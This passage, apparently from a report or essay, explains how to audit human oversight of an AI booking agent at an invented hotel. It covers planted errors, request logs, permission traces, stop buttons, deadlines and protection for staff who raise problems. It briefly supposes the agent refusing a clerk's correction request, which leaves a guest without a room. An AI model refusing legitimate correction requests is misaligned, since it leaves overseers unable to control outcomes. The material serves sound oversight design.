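Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes about 3.9 times as many trials, or nearly 390. A hotel that planted two errors a week for each clerk would need almost four years to reach that number. The hotel could not rank its clerks fairly this way, but it could pool their results to test the service.

The airport method measures only whether people notice a threat. For the hotel, the test also has to cover what happens to the clerk's request:

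1. Create a dummy booking, confirm independently that it is valid and keep a copy of the correct record.
2. Introduce one error by marking the booking as a no-show.
3. Keep a room in reserve and block any charges, so that the test harms nobody.
4. Send a tester to the desk with the confirmation. Record when the clerk notices the error, when the clerk reports it, when an answer arrives and when the tester gets a working key.
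5. End the trial after a set time, such as 15 minutes, and count any later correction as a failure.
6. Include some forged confirmations, to find out how often the clerk or the reviewer accepts a false claim.

The verified reference and the single known error come from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science. The precaution of blocking the consequences comes from *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which describes it for testing people who approve an AI agent's actions. Each error also needs an indisputable right answer, because reviewers can disagree. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for risk in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

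The agent might find a mistake itself, so a corrected booking does not prove that the clerk caused the correction. To check, the auditor can toss a coin each time a clerk notices a planted error and, on tails, ask the clerk to wait out the 15 minutes without sending a request. If the agent corrects bookings just as often without requests, the clerk's requests have no effect on whether it corrects them.

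Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test people who oversee AI agents, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results in performance reviews, and staff might then concentrate on spotting tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. None of these would help a clerk who reported every error and got no answer, so the hotel should first find out at which step corrections fail.

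### Keeping a log of requests

*Human review*, an audit guide from the UK regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to record when reviewers override an AI decision and why. A supervisor who can only make requests has no overrides to record, so the log should contain those requests instead. Each entry should give the time of the request, the evidence for it, the name of the person or system that answered, the result and the time of any correction. It should also identify the fault, so that an auditor can see whether it happens again.

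The share of justified requests that led to a correction before the harm occurred is a better measure than response time. The agent can respond in two seconds by refusing a request, which leaves the hotel guest without a room. Average response time is also misleading if it leaves out unanswered requests. If staff send ten requests, of which four are answered after ten minutes and six are never answered, the average is still ten minutes.

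A fall in the number of logged requests is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because staff may have given up making them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, found that 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably came to approve more, and that scrutiny declined over time. To check for this, an auditor could examine a random sample of cases that nobody questioned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the same check for cases where a reviewer agreed with the machine.

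A union can start a log without access to the software, because its members know what they asked for and when. The union would have to leave out customers' details, and the employer might dispute which requests were justified. Even so, twenty dated reports of the same fault would be hard to dismiss as one employee's complaint.

### Tracing permissions through the day

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a guide to verifying compliance, includes a check that a human can take control of the system "at any time". An auditor can test this by working out who could take control at each hour of the day.

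The trace should start with the accounts and permissions in the software, because an organisation chart may be out of date. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots, offers useful categories: a person may have to approve every action or only the risky ones, may be able to interrupt the system or take it over, or may only review what it has done. The auditor then compares the permissions with the staff rota and phones the people on it without warning, asking each to restore a test booking or stop a copy of the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* separates the time someone takes to acknowledge a problem from the time they take to gain competent control. For example, a manager may answer the phone within a minute but need another 25 minutes to find a laptop and remember a password.

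The result for the invented hotel might look like this:

| Hours | Who can restore a booking | Who can stop the agent | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00–15:00 | Front-office manager | Manager with IT staff | 5 minutes |
| 15:00–23:00 | Duty manager | Vendor's support staff | 20 minutes |
| 23:00–07:00 | Nobody on duty | Nobody on duty | Until 07:00 |

Somebody can restore a booking during 16 hours of the day, or 67% of the time. But if 60% of guests whose bookings were wrongly cancelled arrive after 23:00, when nobody can restore them, only 40% are covered. Staff working at the hours when mistakes come to light should therefore have permission to restore bookings.

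### Letting workers stop what they cannot repair

Car factories have long let workers interrupt a process they cannot fix themselves. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), a Toyota worker who sees a problem signals for help, and a team leader has to arrive before the current work cycle ends. If they cannot solve the problem before the vehicle reaches a fixed point, the line stops. The worker doesn't need to know how to repair the fault or persuade anyone that it is serious.

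People who have a cord may not use it. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) repeats BBC figures showing that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) recounts that Ford had prepared seriously, taking advice from former Georgetown staff and having team leaders answer the calls. The BBC blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. That is plausible, but other differences between the plants may have contributed, and the number of pulls does not measure how many defects the cord prevented.

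Many employers outside car factories have "stop-work authority", a policy that lets any employee halt a job that seems unsafe. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that workers often stopped, mainly to decide how to do the job and rarely because a procedure prompted them. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that stopping depends on circumstances as well as the worker's willingness. Assertiveness training may therefore achieve little if stopping leaves the worker with an unfinished job and nobody to help.

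The hotel could give its clerk a limited version of this power, a button that stops the agent from selling a disputed room for 30 minutes. Needless holds would cost money, but perhaps not much. If a hold costs $5 on average and a lost room costs the hotel $200, the button pays for itself as long as more than one hold in 40 saves a room. Stopping the whole agent would need a much better reason, since it might lock out every late arrival. A hold doesn't help if the agent has already sold the last room.

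### Deadlines and protection from discipline

Toyota's fixed stopping point also works as a deadline, with a consequence if nobody meets it. The hotel could copy this by giving a manager ten minutes to answer a request and automatically restoring the booking if the manager doesn't. Without such a default, the hotel would only add the missed deadline to its statistics while the guests waited.

Someone must be available to respond before the deadline. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes organisations that install a cord or button but have no one readily available to respond. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability in AI applications, says that an escalation route needs a trigger, a named person and a response time, but notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms used simulated conditions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that escalating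 500 actions a day may be less safe than escalating five, because routine cases use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. A tired manager could meet every deadline by approving everything, and a guest with a forged confirmation could wait for the default. The hotel would need to limit the default to one night's stay and check a sample of the manager's answers.

Even a well-staffed channel fails if people are afraid to use it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping a job. An expert quoted by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, says people who use this power must be protected from all negative repercussions, and that new employees and people under pressure from colleagues are likely to hesitate.

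Ontario has a stronger arrangement for workers whose health or safety is in danger. According to the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Right to refuse or to stop work*, a worker who still has reasonable grounds for concern after the first stage can keep refusing while a government inspector investigates. The inspector gives a written decision to the worker, the employer and a safety representative, so the worker does not have to persuade their own manager. Management may offer the job to somebody else in the meantime, but must tell that person about the refusal. An inspector would be too slow and expensive for a disputed hotel booking, but might suit a hospital whose staff repeatedly report the same dangerous alert.

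Protection has the drawback of also covering people who stop work carelessly. An employer can limit this by protecting honest mistakes and disciplining only deliberate misuse. To check whether the protection works, an auditor could compare the shifts, pay and evaluations of staff who often raise problems with those of similar colleagues. A small hotel would have too few staff for a reliable comparison, so confidential interviews would be more useful there.

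### Designing a system that people can interrupt

Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should make temporary interventions easy. After such an intervention the system resumes by itself, whereas an emergency stop ends the process. A driver might pause automatic parking while a group of children passes, take over the steering for a while, or make the car keep a greater distance from a particular tree. The car then continues parking by itself, so the driver doesn't have to remember to switch the automation back on.

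In a hotel, the simplest intervention would be to reject one cancellation. A more powerful one would let the clerk extend that night's no-show deadline when a storm delays flights, correcting many bookings at once without permanently changing the rule. But a mistaken extension would also affect many rooms, so the screen should show the consequences and let the clerk undo it.

Such controls are complex to build, and Herrmann supports the idea with examples, not trials. The controls can also hide a bad system. Herrmann argues that if people have to intervene routinely, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the AI. If clerks recorded each intervention in the request log, the organisation could see how often they intervene.

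### What the clerk's results would have to look like

Suppose an auditor plants 40 errors at the invented hotel. In 20 cases a tester comes to the desk, and in the other 20 the only clue is an e-mail from a guest who expects to be late. The clerks notice all the errors at the desk and none of the others. As in the earlier example of the 40 wrong bookings, they report 16 errors, eight of their requests are granted and four errors are corrected in time, but the auditor now knows where the corrections fail.

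The hotel then introduces the 30-minute hold, puts a manager on call, and automatically restores a booking if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes. In a second round at the desk, 18 of 20 testers get a room in time. In another 20 trials, where the clerks send no request, the agent corrects one booking by itself.

| Test | Before the changes | Result that would count as real control |
|---|---|---|
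| Planted errors at the desk | 4 of 20 corrected in time | At least 18 of 20, and far fewer without a request |
| Request log | Half of requests granted, same fault returns | Nearly all justified requests granted in time, and repeated faults lead to a repair |
| Permissions trace | Nobody available from 23:00 to 07:00 | At every hour, somebody can restore a booking within ten minutes and stop the agent safely |

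Twenty trials are few, but enough to detect a change this large. The true success rate is plausibly about 8% to 42% before the changes and 70% to 97% afterwards. The pass marks are a matter of judgement, and a hospital should set them higher than a hotel does. Passing should also depend on how the service handles the forged confirmations, since a hotel that grants every request would do well on planted errors but lose rooms to fraud.

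The clerk could meet these standards without a "restore" button, because the requests would reliably change what happens to the guests. But if the log recorded clerks rescuing guests from the same no-show rule every week, the clerks would have control over individual bookings but not over the underlying fault. The changes would also not fix the 20 errors that never reached the desk. To catch those, the hotel would need somebody to compare cancellations with guests' e-mails each evening, before the agent resold the rooms.
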